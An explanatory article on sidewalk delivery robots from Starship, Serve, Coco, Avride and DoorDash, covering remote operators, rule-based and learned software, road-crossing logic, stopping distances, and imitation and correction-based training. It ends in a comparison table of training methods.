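# Delivery robots: written rules, learned behaviour and the remote operator as a safety fallback

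## What is a delivery robot, and who is behind it?

A delivery robot is a small electric vehicle, with nobody on board, that carries meals, groceries or parcels a short distance from a shop to a customer. Most keep to pavements and pedestrian crossings. Some also use the road, such as Dot, a robot from the American food-ordering platform DoorDash, according to The Salt Lake Tribune's *Robot in your bike lane?* (2026).

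Starship Technologies has the largest fleet of delivery robots. Ahti Heinla and Janus Friis, both formerly of the internet-telephone company Skype, founded it in 2014. Its head of hardware, Chris Smith, recalled in the Pulse 2.0 interview *Starship* that people supervised the early prototypes for safety. In 2019 the company took its robots to George Mason University in Virginia, and campuses, where many hungry students live close together, became a testing ground for delivery robots, according to Axios' *A new class of delivery bots heads to campus* (2026).

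Companies call these robots autonomous, and software does most of the driving. But a remote operator backs up the software by watching, advising or driving the robot over a data link. Companies also call this person a supervisor, pilot or assistant. Field staff work closer to the robots, with vans, spare batteries and cleaning cloths.

### One order, from kitchen to kerb

A delivery robot's day starts with the field staff. Serve Robotics, a Californian company that grew out of the delivery firm Postmates, sends its robots out from a depot near the streets they work in, according to its annual report for 2025 (*Form 10-K*). In Britain, another Californian company, Coco Robotics, has given the field work to Tyred, a contractor that already kept shared e-bikes and scooters running. *Coco appoints Tyred as UK partner for delivery robot fleet operations* (Musa, 2026), an article that its outlet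 marks as partner content, lists Tyred's duties as moving robots to their zones each morning, swapping batteries, repairing and cleaning, rescuing robots that are stuck, and storing them overnight.

A customer orders dinner in an app. Serve's robots send their position and status to platforms such as DoorDash, and the platform sends back a delivery request. Coco has linked its system to DoorDash and Uber Eats in a similar way, so restaurant staff don't have to type anything in, according to Coco Robotics (2026). The robot drives to the restaurant and waits outside while an alert appears on the staff's tablet or till. The alert may fail to appear, or staff may mix up the bags when two robots are waiting. Serve now gives restaurants a free device, Beacon, that announces the robot and identifies the order to load, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Serve Robotics expands DoorDash deal, adds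 Grubhub post-Uber Split*. Someone from the kitchen puts the bag in the locked compartment, and the robot leaves.

During a trip, the software steers the robot while the operator follows the fleet by video over the mobile network. Serve says operators may step in at road crossings and when a robot cannot get through the conditions in front of it. In remote assistance, the operator supplies information, approval or a route, for example by checking the video and confirming that the road is clear, and the robot still does the driving. An operator who takes over the steering and the speed is doing remote driving. When the robot cannot continue, it enters a safe stop, usually standing still until help comes. Engineers call this state a minimal risk condition.

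Robots also stop for reasons that don't require an operator. Avride, which also develops driverless taxis, has robots that in most cases stop and wait if somebody interferes with them, then drive on, according to a spokesperson's statement in PhillyVoice's *More food delivery robots — now from Grubhub — will start taking orders* (2026). When a fallen branch or scooter is in the way, Coco's robots get a new route, and the obstacle goes onto a shared map so that the next robot avoids it, Coco vice president Carl Hansen said in WTOP News' *Your next DC food delivery could arrive via a WALL-E like robot* (2026). He did not say whether software or a person picks the detour.

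Remote operators cannot fix every problem. If the robot is damaged or its battery is too low for the trip home, Serve sends a nearby employee to repair it or bring it back.

At the destination, the customer comes to the kerb, unlocks the compartment with a phone or the robot's touch screen, and takes the food. Coco's robot then drives back to its restaurant. Serve's robot takes more orders until night, then returns to the depot for charging, maintenance and any upgrades.

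Serve's chief executive, Ali Kashani, said that its robots complete 99.9% of the deliveries they pick up, according to NewsBreak's *Serve Robotics Q3 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026). This rate includes deliveries where an operator had to help along the way, so it doesn't measure how well the software drives alone.

### The machine

Delivery robots vary considerably in size. Starship's six-wheeled robot carries up to 22 pounds (10 kg) and runs for more than 18 hours between charges. Avride's weighs about 150 pounds (68 kg), and the ones at Bowling Green State University in Ohio can hold a stack of five or six large pizzas. Serve's third-generation robot holds four 16-inch pizzas and can travel 48 miles (77 km) on a charge.

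The robots also differ in speed. Starship's move at walking pace, roughly 6 km/h. Coco's have a limit of 5 mph (8 km/h) and slow to match a pedestrian in front. Serve's third generation can reach 11 mph (18 km/h), three times walking pace. Because kinetic energy grows with the square of speed, a robot at that speed would hit an obstacle with nine times the energy of a robot of the same weight at walking pace.

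Serve's robots sense their surroundings with a combination of cameras, lidar and ultrasonic sensors, so that one type of sensor can make up for another's weakness. Lidar measures distance with laser light, and ultrasonic sensors measure short distances with pulses of sound. Cameras can capture the colour of a traffic light, which the other two cannot, but they need daylight or lamps. Starship's robots use cameras and radar, among other sensors.

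The data go to a computer inside the robot. This improves safety because the robot can brake without waiting for the network. Serve's third generation uses Nvidia's Jetson Orin, a compact computer suited to neural networks, according to NVIDIA's *Robotics and Edge AI*. Avride chose the same platform, according to Domus' *Soon in Austin, Texas, small shipments will be delivered by these robots* (2024). The mobile link carries video to the operator and instructions back. Serve adds a mechanical brake that stops the robot if power, electronics or computing fails.

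### Five tasks between the sensor and the wheel

Suppose a robot is rolling towards a café whose tables take up half the pavement, and a child steps out of the door. The software first has to locate the robot, usually by comparing sensor data with a map (Coco maps the pavements of a neighbourhood before it opens there). It also has to perceive the tables, the kerb and the child from raw images and distances. It then has to predict where the child will be in the next few seconds, plan a path and a speed that avoid that spot, and control the motors and brakes so that the wheels follow the plan. An error in one step affects the steps after it, so if the software fails to perceive the child, it won't plan a path around her.

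Engineers can build each link in either of two ways. Rule-based behaviour is written out in code as explicit conditions, limits and procedures. Coco's safety buffer, for example, could be a rule that lowers the robot's top speed when a pedestrian comes within a certain distance and stops it when someone comes closer still. A learned component is part of the software, usually a neural network, whose behaviour was set by training on examples. A network can learn to recognise a doorway from thousands of pictures, which is useful because nobody can write down what a doorway looks like from every angle. Serve uses trained models to identify pavement surfaces, junctions, traffic signals, obstacles, pedestrians and vehicles, and to predict the paths of moving objects.

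A hybrid system is a robot whose software combines learned components with written rules. The alternative is an end-to-end policy, a single trained model that turns sensor data directly into a path or driving commands. Robots of either design will eventually meet an unfamiliar situation, meaning a scene that the rules do not cover or that differs from the training data.

### What "autonomous" promises

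Companies limit the number of such scenes by limiting where and when the robots drive. The operational design domain is the set of places, speeds, weather and other conditions in which a robot is designed to work. DoorDash already runs its robot Dot elsewhere in what it calls "everyday" conditions. To widen Dot's domain, in November 2026 it was running a pilot in Salt Lake City to collect experience of rain and snow and build a safety case, the argued evidence that the robot is safe enough there. Widening the domain sometimes requires hardware changes too. Coco's batteries drained faster in the Finnish cold, and the company started using studded tyres. After Miami's rains, it designed its next model to survive being under water, according to Entrepreneur's *2 UCLA Students Thought Food Delivery Was Broken*.

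Starship and Serve both claim Level 4 autonomy. On the scale engineers use for cars, this means that a vehicle drives without human supervision within its operational design domain (the conditions it is designed for) and can reach a safe stop unaided. Serve describes its robots more loosely, saying they can operate without humans in the loop "for periods of time" and in certain environments. That description could also fit a robot that drives itself between junctions but waits for a supervisor's approval at each one.

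The useful measure is the intervention rate, which is how often a person has to help, whether per delivery, crossing, kilometre or hour. Robohub's *Robot Talk Episode 158* (2026), a podcast page, describes Starship's fleet as working "without human intervention". Smith says this is true of 99% of road crossings. With more than 125,000 crossings a day, a person stepped in on the other 1%, or about 1,250 crossings a day.

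A fleet that makes 99% of its crossings without help could still need help at a crossing on roughly one delivery in five. Starship Technologies' *Autonomous Delivery Moves Into the Mainstream* (2026) reports about 200 million crossings and 10 million deliveries, or about 20 crossings per delivery, including empty runs. If 1% of crossings need help and these are randomly distributed, the share of deliveries with at least one assisted crossing is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. This estimate is rough because it combines a lifetime average with a current rate, and because the crossings that need help are probably concentrated at a few difficult junctions, which would lower the share.

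### The fleets in 2026

The counts below are the companies' own claims. Distill Intelligence, a service that tracks company news, reports Avride's count in *Avride's fleet of 500 robots passes 600,000 deliveries*. There is no comparable count for Dot.

| Company | Robots | Deliveries to date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starship | over 3,000 (April 2026) | over 10 million | Starship Technologies |
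| Serve | 2,000 (November 2026) | over 100,000 (undated, probably well out of date) | NewsBreak; NVIDIA |
| Coco | over 1,000 built (November 2026) | over 500,000 (August 2026) | Musa; Coco Robotics |
| Avride | 500 (mid-2026) | over 600,000 | Distill Intelligence |

A company may own more robots than it has work for. Serve had only 792 robots active on an average day in the second quarter of 2026, and it gave low use as a reason for letting its contract with Uber lapse in early 2027. Starship's total predates its June announcement that it would leave American campuses and move over 1,200 robots to grocery delivery. Robohub had put the fleet at "over 2,700" a week before that announcement. Avride's figure of more than 1,000 includes its cars, and only several hundred of the vehicles are delivery robots, according to CFi.CN's *2030城区自动配送或成主流 Avride部署超千台* (2026).

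An Avride robot averages 10 deliveries a day and makes more than 25 when demand surges, according to Food On Demand's *Uber Avride Roll Out Autonomous Delivery in Northern Virginia*. Ohio State University's 125 Avride robots make about 1,500 deliveries on a typical day, or 12 each. Ten or twelve delivery fees will hardly pay for a person to watch one robot all day, so the business depends on how many robots each operator can oversee.

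### Why not wait until the robots need nobody?

Serve writes in its annual report that a robot that is safe and reliable without human help takes "substantially more time and capital investment" than one that is mostly automated and can occasionally call on a person. The company wants that person above all for safety-critical decisions with high consequences. Its argument is commercial, because it rests on having the combination sooner and for less money. Serve does not address there whether the combination is safer than a finished autonomous robot would be.

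If the companies had waited, they would also have missed out on training data. Serve expects to improve its models with the unusual cases its fleet encounters every day, and Heinla credits the campuses with giving Starship "real-world delivery data that no lab could provide". A fallback operator lets a company put an unfinished robot on the street and collect the data needed to finish it. Coco relied on remote operators more than most companies did. People steered its early robots remotely, and the company has since been moving away from remote driving.

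In the same annual report, though, Serve argues that robots relying mainly on human oversight cannot reach the highest levels of safety, because people make mistakes. It uses supervisors only in specific situations that it has defined in advance. If a supervisor's command would risk a collision, the automatic emergency brake overrides the command and stops the robot.

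## Which of the robot's decisions follow written rules, and which are learned?

Serve's emergency brake follows a written rule, but it can only act on obstacles the robot has detected, and trained models do most of the detection. Most of a delivery robot's decisions combine written rules and trained models in this way. Heinla, who runs Starship, described its software as a combination of C++ code, neural networks and remote human help, according to TBPN Digest's *Starship's Ahti Heinla* (2025). He preferred this to an end-to-end policy because Starship has to show that its robots are reliable over 100,000 road crossings a day. At that volume, an error that affects one crossing in a million would happen every ten days on average.

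Serve divides the work similarly, according to *Safety at Serve, from Principle to Practice*, a company article by its head of safety (Streeter, 2026). Learned models handle perception, a risk map informs navigation, and a layer of written rules keeps the robot within fixed safety limits.

A robot uses all of this software within a few seconds when it crosses a road. Suppose it must cross a two-lane street, 7 metres from kerb to kerb, with no traffic light. A van is parked near the crossing point and a car is coming from the left. Starship has published a lot about how a robot could handle this, mostly in patent applications. *Mobile Robot Having Collision Avoidance System for Crossing a Road* (Korjus, Heinla and Reinpõld, 2023), which goes back to a 2017 filing, gives the fullest account. Patent applications cover designs that a company wants to protect, so the robots on the street may work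 differently.

### Before the kerb

Starship's robots cross roads only at suitable points that the company has mapped in advance, according to Starship Technologies' *Robots and road users* (2022). These can be zebra crossings, traffic lights or unmarked places. The robot follows a written rule that if the map has no approved crossing at a location, it must take another route.

To apply the rule, the robot has to know where it is. Starship's robots combine computer vision with GPS to locate themselves "down to the inch", according to Starship Technologies' *What can we help you with?*. Korjus and colleagues mention one method that uses lines extracted from camera images to work out the robot's position. Engineers can program this geometry without training a model. Where no map exists, a robot can build one as it drives while locating itself on it, which is called simultaneous localisation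 and mapping (SLAM). Vision Systems Design's *Mobile Robots Use Machine Vision to Deliver Food* (2023) describes SLAM as a common technique in food-delivery robots.

A company would want to approve each crossing because a robot may not detect a fast car early enough to cross safely. At 6 km/h, the robot takes 4.2 seconds to cross a 7-metre road. Starship says its robots can detect moving objects up to 90 metres away. A car at 50 km/h takes 6.5 seconds to travel that far, so a robot that sets off when nothing is in range will reach the far kerb with about 2 seconds to spare. At 80 km/h, the car takes only 4.05 seconds and could hit the robot just before it gets off the road, unless the driver brakes. Keeping the crossing off the map prevents this, whereas better decisions at the kerb cannot, because the car was out of range when the robot had to decide.

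Even the choice of routes can depend partly on data. Serve uses what Streeter calls a "continually learning" layer of route analysis to decide where its robots may go as their abilities improve. Serve's maps also mark construction zones and enclosed spaces.

### Finding the car

At the kerb, the robot has to detect cars. A camera image is a large array of numbers that represent the brightness of each pixel. These numbers change a lot when the sun goes down or a parked van hides half of a car, so Starship trains an object detector, a neural network that takes in images and returns a list of boxes, each with a class, such as "car" or "pedestrian", and a confidence score.

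*How neural networks help delivery robots navigate* (Pärnamaa, 2018), by a Starship engineer, explains how the company trains the network. The network starts with random weights, the numbers that determine how it turns pixels into boxes, so its first boxes are random too. Engineers then give it images on which people have marked the correct boxes. An optimisation algorithm compares the network's boxes with the correct ones and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. After many rounds, the early layers responded to horizontal and vertical edges, the middle layers to textures, and the higher layers to car parts and whole objects.

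People still have to decide what counts as a correct detection. Starship's engineers had to choose whether the network should detect a car reflected in a window or a person on a poster, and whether a trailer loaded with cars was one object or several. Their choices are rules of a sort, but they reach the robot only through the training examples, not through written code.

A random sample of street images has plenty of pedestrians and cars but too few motorcycles and skaters to train the network to detect them reliably. Starship's team had to search its data for rare and difficult cases because the network otherwise stopped improving.

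The confidence score usually runs from 0 to 1. A raw score of 0.8 does not necessarily mean an 80% probability that the object is there, because a network's raw scores may not match real frequencies. A detector is calibrated if they do match, so that about 80% of the boxes that score 0.8 are correct.

Other parts of the software often need a yes or no, so engineers set a threshold, and the software ignores every box that scores below it. Recall is the share of real objects that the detector finds at that threshold, and precision is the share of its detections that are real. The figures below are invented, for a street where 100 cars pass the robot.

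| Threshold | Cars found | Cars missed | False alarms | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 80 | 20 | 2 | 80% | 98% |
| 0.5 | 92 | 8 | 13 | 92% | 88% |
| 0.2 | 99 | 1 | 66 | 99% | 60% |

Lowering the threshold from 0.9 to 0.2 finds 19 more cars but adds 64 false alarms. This is worthwhile for a robot waiting at the kerb, because a false alarm delays it by a few seconds, while a missed car could destroy it or make a driver swerve. On a busy pavement, though, a robot that braked this often for pedestrians who weren't there would hardly get anywhere, and people walking behind it might trip over it.

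### Why a better detector may leave the robot no better

Pärnamaa writes that dozens of components use the detector's output and that each needs its own level of precision and recall, so no single threshold suits the whole robot. Engineers set those levels for the current detector, so replacing it causes trouble.

Suppose a new detector is better at telling cars from shadows but gives higher scores to everything. A shadow that used to score 0.4 now scores 0.6, and a car that used to score 0.7 now scores 0.95. A component that brakes for anything scoring above 0.5 will now brake for the shadow, so the robot drives worse even though its detector is better. Raising the threshold would fix that component, but the engineers would have to find and adjust all the other thresholds too.

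A new detector may also do better on average but worse on large cars, and detecting large cars matters more when a robot is crossing a road than a good average does. Starship deals with both problems by calibrating the scores and by testing each new detector on several separate groups of images, to check that performance has not dropped on any group. Pärnamaa wrote in 2018, and Starship has surely replaced its networks since, but the difficulty remains for any robot whose written code depends on a trained model's scores.

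### Where the car will be in four seconds

A single image doesn't show how fast the car is moving. Tracking software links the boxes in successive images to the same object and works out its speed and direction. Engineers usually write this part themselves. A common method, the Kalman filter, predicts where the object should be in the next image and combines this prediction with the new measurement. The resulting estimate lies between the two, closer to whichever is less uncertain.

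Tracking can make up for some of the detector's misses. If the detector missed the car in one image out of five, and each miss were independent, it would miss the car in all of five consecutive images only about once in 3,000 times. But real misses are rarely independent. For example, low sun that hides the car in one image will still be there in the next.

The robot then has to predict the car's path. Companies differ in how much of this step they write as rules and how much they train. In the application by Korjus and colleagues, the software calculates the path from the object's speed, direction and acceleration with a few lines of physics. A later Starship application adds data, as patent attorney Chris Froud explains in TLI Magazine's *Starship Technologies’ Autonomous Delivery Cart*. The software extends the car's past movement into the future, then corrects the result with records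 of how earlier cars drove along the same road. For example, if most cars slow down for a bend just before the crossing, the software would predict a later arrival than the physics alone suggests.

Serve's trained models for this step have an advantage with pedestrians, who stop abruptly and turn without signalling. A model trained on enough examples could learn that someone who turns towards the kerb often steps off it, whereas a calculation from past speed would predict that the person keeps walking straight.

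### Wait or go

The decision to cross can follow a short list of written conditions. Korjus and colleagues propose that the robot may go if the traffic light, where there is one, permits it and no moving object is on a path that could lead to a collision. The robot must also be reasonably sure that bad weather isn't hiding a car, and they suggest at least 80% certainty, or preferably 90%. The chance of a crash would be lower than the remaining 10% or 20%, because there is usually no hidden car and the robot keeps checking for traffic while it crosses.

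All of these conditions depend on sensing, and the robot may use trained models to detect the colour of the light and the presence of a car. MIT Technology Review once reported that Starship's robots could cross only half of their roads independently, and attributed this to cheap computers and sensors. Starship now claims 99%. An improvement like this doesn't require new rules, because a robot with better sensing will meet the same conditions more often.

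Engineers often organise such conditions as a state machine. The robot is always in exactly one state, and written conditions determine when it changes to another. The flowcharts in the application by Korjus and colleagues work like a machine with four states: approach, wait, cross and avoid. At the kerb, the robot waits and periodically checks the road. Once the conditions hold, it starts to cross. If a dangerous object appears, the robot switches to avoiding it, and after retreating to the pavement, it waits again.

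A written rule can use a learned model's output, as in the switch from crossing to avoiding. The robot may use deep learning to classify the approaching object, but it then applies fixed criteria to decide whether to react. In one version, the object's path must come within about 30 centimetres of the robot's, the object must be at least as big as a cyclist, and its front must point within about 20 degrees of the robot.

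If the robot has not reached the middle of the lane, it checks that nobody is behind it and reverses. One version limits this to 1.5 metres so that the robot doesn't end up in the middle of the pavement. If it has passed the middle, it checks that the way ahead is clear and speeds up. If people block both directions, it can brake, make a loud noise or flash its lights. An engineer can read these rules and list in advance every case in which the robot will reverse, which nobody can do by reading the weights of a neural network.

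Serve Robotics has used the same approach on the pavement. In December 2025 it advertised for a *Lead Robotics Software Engineer, Behavior Planning* to build a "state machine/behavior tree" to cover cruising, overtaking, peeking or yielding, and stopping or moving aside. A behaviour tree arranges conditions and actions in a hierarchy.

According to Starship Technologies' *Robots ‘in the wild’* (2022), when the company's robots meet a pedestrian, they either slow down and steer around the person or stop, depending on the distance. On a narrow pavement, they reverse out of the way.

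### The cheapest path

A state such as "cruise" or "cross" doesn't specify the robot's exact path, so the software often uses a cost map to choose one. It divides the ground around the robot into small squares and gives each one a number, which is low for clear pavement, higher next to a pedestrian and prohibitively high for a wall. A search algorithm such as Dijkstra's can then find the route with the lowest total without trying every possible route.

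Suppose the direct route to the crossing passes through ten squares, three of them next to a pedestrian. If a clear square carries a penalty of 1 and a square near a person carries 10, the direct route totals 7 + 30 = 37. A detour through 13 clear squares totals 13, so the robot takes it. If the engineers had set the penalty near people at 1.5, the direct route would total 11.5 and the robot would pass close to the pedestrian. How much room the robot gives people therefore depends on that penalty and on whether the detector finds them.

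For a road crossing, the map needs to include time, since a square that is safe now may have a car in it two seconds later. The later Starship application does this with a time-to-collision map, which marks where and when a collision is likely. The software then looks for a plan that avoids those places at those times. In the application's example, the robot lets the car pass and then sets off.

Serve's robots weigh risk in a similar way. Streeter writes that the robot evaluates how risk is distributed all around it, not just directly ahead, and finds the safest way through. As a result, Serve Robotics says, its robots "favor clear, wide paths" and go around congested pavements where they can.

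### Room to stop

However good the path is, the robot must be able to stop on it. The stopping distance follows from school physics:

d = vt + v²/2a

Here v is the speed, t is the reaction time before the brakes act, and a is the deceleration. The first term is the distance the robot covers before it starts to brake, and the second is the distance it covers while braking.

Suppose, for illustration, that the robot reacts in 0.2 seconds and brakes gently at 2 m/s². At 6 km/h (1.67 m/s), it travels 0.33 metres while reacting and 0.69 metres while braking, so it stops in about 1.0 metre. At 11 mph (4.92 m/s), it travels 0.98 metres while reacting and 6.04 metres while braking, or about 7 metres in total. The stopping distance grows almost sevenfold when the speed roughly triples because braking distance increases with the square of speed.

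Serve designs its robots to brake harder than this, at roughly 0.5 g, or 4.9 m/s². Streeter says pedestrians, bicycles and cars slow down at about the same rate, so people nearby will find the stop familiar. The table uses the same 0.2-second reaction time and adds an invented value for a slippery pavement.

| Deceleration | Stopping distance at 6 km/h | Stopping distance at 11 mph |
|---|---|---|
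| 1 m/s² (slippery, illustrative) | 1.7 m | 13.1 m |
| 2 m/s² (illustrative) | 1.0 m | 7.0 m |
| 4.9 m/s² (Serve's design) | 0.6 m | 3.4 m |

The last column rarely applies to Serve's robots. They move at 3 to 5 mph, according to an essay by the company's chief executive (Kashani, 2026, in *Building Robots in Public*). At 5 mph, with braking at 0.5 g, the stopping distance is just under 1 metre.

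Engineers can rearrange the formula to set a speed limit. A robot that can see clearly for a distance d may drive no faster than √(a²t² + 2ad) − at. With the illustrative values, 3 metres of clear view before a blind corner allow 11 km/h, and 1 metre allows about 6 km/h. This fits Serve's policy of driving quickly in open areas and slowing down near blind corners and crowds. The formula assumes that the obstacle stands still, so the robot would need extra room to stop for a child running towards it.

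Reaction time includes the detector's computing time. In 2018, accurate detectors in academic papers processed about five images a second, Pärnamaa notes, so one image would have used up the whole 0.2 seconds. Starship instead built a small network that processed more than 2,000 images a second on a consumer graphics card. The robot had less computing power than such a card, to save money and battery.

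### Two ways of going wrong

The stopping rule always gives the same result for the same numbers, so engineers can reproduce any failure. The cause is a wrong number or a case that the rule's author did not foresee.

Korjus and colleagues, for example, suggest that on a one-way street the robot may wait for more evidence before reacting to an object that seems to approach from the wrong direction, because the detection is probably false. This rule will usually be right, but it will fail when a cyclist rides against the traffic. Anyone who reads the rule can foresee that failure and test for it.

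The alternative also has drawbacks. The same application proposes an avoidance routine that reacts even where the map rules out traffic, on the grounds that many false alarms are far better than a few collisions. But it also warns that a sudden manoeuvre among a crowd of pedestrians can itself be dangerous.

Rules can also suit one city but not another. MJ Burk Chun, a co-founder of Serve, gives an example in *Confused by baby goats, having car nightmares, struggling to move from LA* (Lichtenberg, 2025). Serve had tuned its routing to be cautious around the fast, busy junctions of Los Angeles, but that much caution was unnecessary in Miami Beach, where drivers tend to cruise.

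Trained models fail less predictably. Burk Chun also described a Serve robot in Los Angeles that froze in front of a pet baby goat, an animal its training data had not prepared it for. Freezing was a fairly harmless failure.

Pärnamaa also describes what happens when electric scooters suddenly appear on pavements and the detector has not been trained to recognise them. The detector's output conflicts with the other sensors, so the robot requests help from an operator. This slows deliveries, but somebody finds out about the problem.

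A model can also be wrong with high confidence. Suppose a surface model has learned four classes: pavement, road, grass and gravel. Many classifiers have to divide a total score of 1 among the classes they know, and this model has no class for "something else". Wet cement is flat, grey and smooth like pavement, so the model might give pavement a score of 0.97. Lidar would also measure a flat surface, so it would not reveal the error.

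Every rule after that would work as intended. The cost map would give the cement a low cost, perhaps the lowest on the pavement, since people keep off it and the robot favours clear, wide paths. The stopping rule would not trigger, the state machine would stay in "cruise", and the first sign of trouble would be the wheels sinking in.

In a similar incident in August 2023, a driverless Chevrolet Bolt belonging to the robotaxi company Cruise drove into wet concrete in San Francisco. The car had entered a construction site before its front wheels sank, according to Government Technology, and Cruise confirmed the incident. A local resident, Paul Harvey, guessed at the cause in a report by Carscoops: "It thinks it's a road and it ain't." The car may have misjudged the surface, but it may also have failed to detect a barrier, or had no rule against entering the site.

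An engineer who anticipates wet cement can write a rule against it, such as never entering an area behind cones or tape. The rule will work if the builders have put cones out and the detector finds them. Similarly, after one of Serve's robots drove through the glass of a bus shelter in Chicago in March 2026, the company quickly changed its software so that its robots slow down near bus shelters. Serve's chief executive said in GRASP Lab's *Delivery robots still learning from ‘edge cases,’ scientists say* (2026) that three sensors had simultaneously failed to detect the glass.

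This written rule compensates for a gap in perception. A slower robot gives its sensors more time and hits the glass with less energy, though the glass itself is no easier to detect. Like most rules, it covers only the cases it was written for. If Serve wrote it only for bus shelters, it won't help with a glass shopfront or door.

### Labels for parts, not for robots

The robot at the imaginary crossing relied on both written rules and learned models, so neither "rule-based" nor "learned" describes all of it. People approved the location, a trained model found the car, and written code tracked it. The prediction came from physics, old traffic records or another trained model, depending on the company. The robot then applied written conditions to these results to decide whether to go.

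Even a single component can be hard to classify as written or learned. Engineers choose a detector's threshold, but they apply it to a learned score. Starship's engineers also built some of their knowledge into the networks. Knowing whether the robot is on a pavement or a road crossing helps with labelling each pixel of an image, so the engineers gave the network that does this a clue about the whole scene, and training determined how much the network used it. A correction based on old traffic records comes from data, but it may be only a table of averages.

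To keep the robot safe, engineers need to know whether a written rule or a learned detector caused a mistake, because the repairs differ. They can correct a bad rule by changing the code and testing the cases it affects. To correct a detector, they have to collect examples of what it missed, retrain it, and check the dozens of components that depend on its scores.

The division between written rules and learned behaviour is also changing. Serve's job advertisement favoured candidates who had combined learned planners with traditional ones. According to NVIDIA's *How Serve Robotics Achieved 99.8% Success for Last-Mile Autonomous Delivery*, Serve began adding foundation models (large networks trained on broad data) to its existing software after buying Vayu Robotics. Streeter now writes that the robot's software "combines end-to-end learning with rule-based safety constraints".

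## Can all of the driving be learned, and could anyone show that it is safe?

Some developers want to do without written limits like Serve's and let an end-to-end policy do all of the driving. Nobody would have to write a rule for passing a pram or set a penalty for driving close to people, because the network would learn to handle both from examples. Engineers would also avoid a problem Starship had, where a new detector network could disrupt the thresholds of dozens of other components.

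### Copying the operator

A company whose operators drive robots remotely already has examples to train a network on. The robot can record what its cameras saw and how the operator steered, and engineers can train the network to steer the same way, which is called imitation learning. In its simplest form, behaviour cloning, the network learns to propose a path close to the operator's for each recorded image.

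*From Imitation to Alignment* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses about 300 hours of such recordings from 281 remotely driven robots in several cities, but doesn't name the company that ran the fleet. Its network, FlowPilot, takes in a GPS goal and 11 successive images from a single camera, and predicts the robot's path for the next four seconds.

Operators don't all drive the same way, which makes them hard to copy. If half of them pass a lamp post 50 cm to its left and the rest pass it 50 cm to its right, a network that minimises the average squared error will predict the mean of the two paths, which runs straight into the lamp post. He and colleagues avoid this by grouping the recorded paths into 64 typical ones. The network scores each typical path and refines it using flow matching, which here shifts random noise towards a plausible path in four steps. The robot can then follow a high-scoring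 path instead of an average.

The network may also learn to steer straight for the goal and ignore obstacles, because doing so matches the recordings often enough for it to do fairly well in training. To prevent this, the researchers hid the goal in about 90% of the training examples and added a gate that limits how much weight the network gives the goal. Without the gate, the robot's success rate in simulation fell from 42% to 29%.

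### Why small errors grow

Suppose a trained robot drifts ten centimetres towards the kerb. Operators mostly keep to the middle of the pavement, so its training recordings contain few images from the edge and few examples of steering back. The network's next prediction is therefore a little worse, and the robot moves closer to the kerb, where the recordings contain even fewer examples.

A simple worst case shows how quickly this can get out of hand. A trip consists of T decisions, and in familiar surroundings the robot gets each one wrong with probability ε. After its first mistake it is lost and gets every remaining decision wrong. A mistake at the first decision then costs T wrong decisions, a mistake at the second costs T − 1, and so on. The expected number of wrong decisions is at most

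ε(T + (T − 1) + … + 1) = εT(T + 1)/2

If the robot makes one mistake in every 1,000 decisions, the limit is about 5 wrong decisions on a trip of 100 decisions and about 20 on a trip of 200, so doubling the trip quadruples the limit. A robot that recovered at once from every mistake would average only 0.1 and 0.2 wrong decisions on the same trips.

### Training on the corrections

In 2011 Stéphane Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Drew Bagnell proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation". Engineers train a network on an expert's driving and then let the network drive. It gets into situations that the expert never encountered, and the expert supplies the right action for each one. The engineers add these examples to the old data, retrain the network and repeat. After a few rounds, the data include examples of how to steer back from the edge of the pavement.

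With enough rounds, at least one of the resulting networks has an expected extra cost, compared with the expert, of no more than

uTε + a constant

ε is the lowest error rate that a network of this kind can reach on the situations collected in all the rounds. The new quantity, u, is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost of the trip if the expert drives afterwards. If the expert needs three decisions to get the robot back to the middle of the pavement, u is 3. With an ε of 1 in 1,000, the first term is 0.3 for 100 decisions and 0.6 for 200, so it grows only in proportion to the length of the trip.

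The result is weaker at a road crossing. Even an expert may be unable to save a robot that has rolled in front of a car, so u is very large and the limit is of little use. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that ε will be small. A network that can't tell glass from air will keep making that mistake however many rounds the engineers run.

DAgger is awkward to use with people on a real street, because the robot has to carry on with its mistake while the expert only records what it should have done. In a variant called HG-DAgger ("human-gated"), the expert takes over when the robot drives badly, and engineers train the robot on what the expert does next. Delivery companies can collect this kind of data in ordinary service, since their operators already step in. But the data covers only the moments when somebody noticed a problem. If the robot and the operator both misjudge wet cement, there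 is no correction to learn from.

### A walk in Atlanta

Sorokin, Tan and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Navigate Sidewalks in Outdoor Environments*, avoided the danger by running DAgger in simulation, with another network as the expert. This teacher had a bird's-eye view of the simulated pavement and reached its goal in 83% of validation trials. The student had only a camera, lidar and the direction of the goal. Because the teacher was software, it could supply the right action for every situation the student got into, with no pedestrians at risk.

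The researchers then put the student on a four-legged robot and tested it on a 15-metre obstacle course in a park, where it succeeded in 83% of its attempts. This student used intermediate features from a network trained to label pavement and other surfaces. A version that used raw camera images had done nearly as well in simulation, at 73%, but managed only 25% in the park, where it tended to head for brightly lit ground.

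On 3.2 km of pavements and trails in Atlanta, the robot avoided 17 of 19 obstacles and bumped into a bin and a narrow pole. Its longest stretch without help was 320 metres. It often turned into driveways, which the simulated towns didn't have. A person drove it across every road. Someone had to walk beside it with the phone that supplied its GPS position, because the robot's footsteps shook the phone too much.

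### Learning what the operator would rather do

Five years later, He and colleagues used corrections differently. When an operator takes over from FlowPilot, the system records what the operator did and what the network was about to do. Training then raises the score of the typical path nearest to the operator's, relative to the score of the one nearest to the network's plan. With p⁺ and p⁻ for the probabilities that the network gives these two paths, the quantity to minimise is

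−log σ(β(log p⁺ − log p⁻))

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly the comparison counts. With β = 1, if the network gives the operator's path a probability of 0.1 and its own path 0.4, the loss is 1.6. If training reverses the two probabilities, the loss falls to 0.2.

The real-world corrections came to about 13,000 frames, or some 11 minutes if the cameras recorded them at 20 frames a second, like the main data. Retraining a network on so little data can easily erase what it learned earlier, so he and his colleagues added a penalty for moving far from the original network.

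They compared several ways of using corrections on 20-metre stretches of simulated pavement, with 300 trials for each method. A planning program took the operator's place. The table gives the results for the standard robot.

| Training | Reached the goal | Collided | Left the pavement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 42% | 43% | 1% |
| HG-DAgger | 31% | 24% | 30% |
| Preferences, without the penalty | 29% | 50% | 18% |
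| Preferences, with the penalty | 55% | 31% | 14% |

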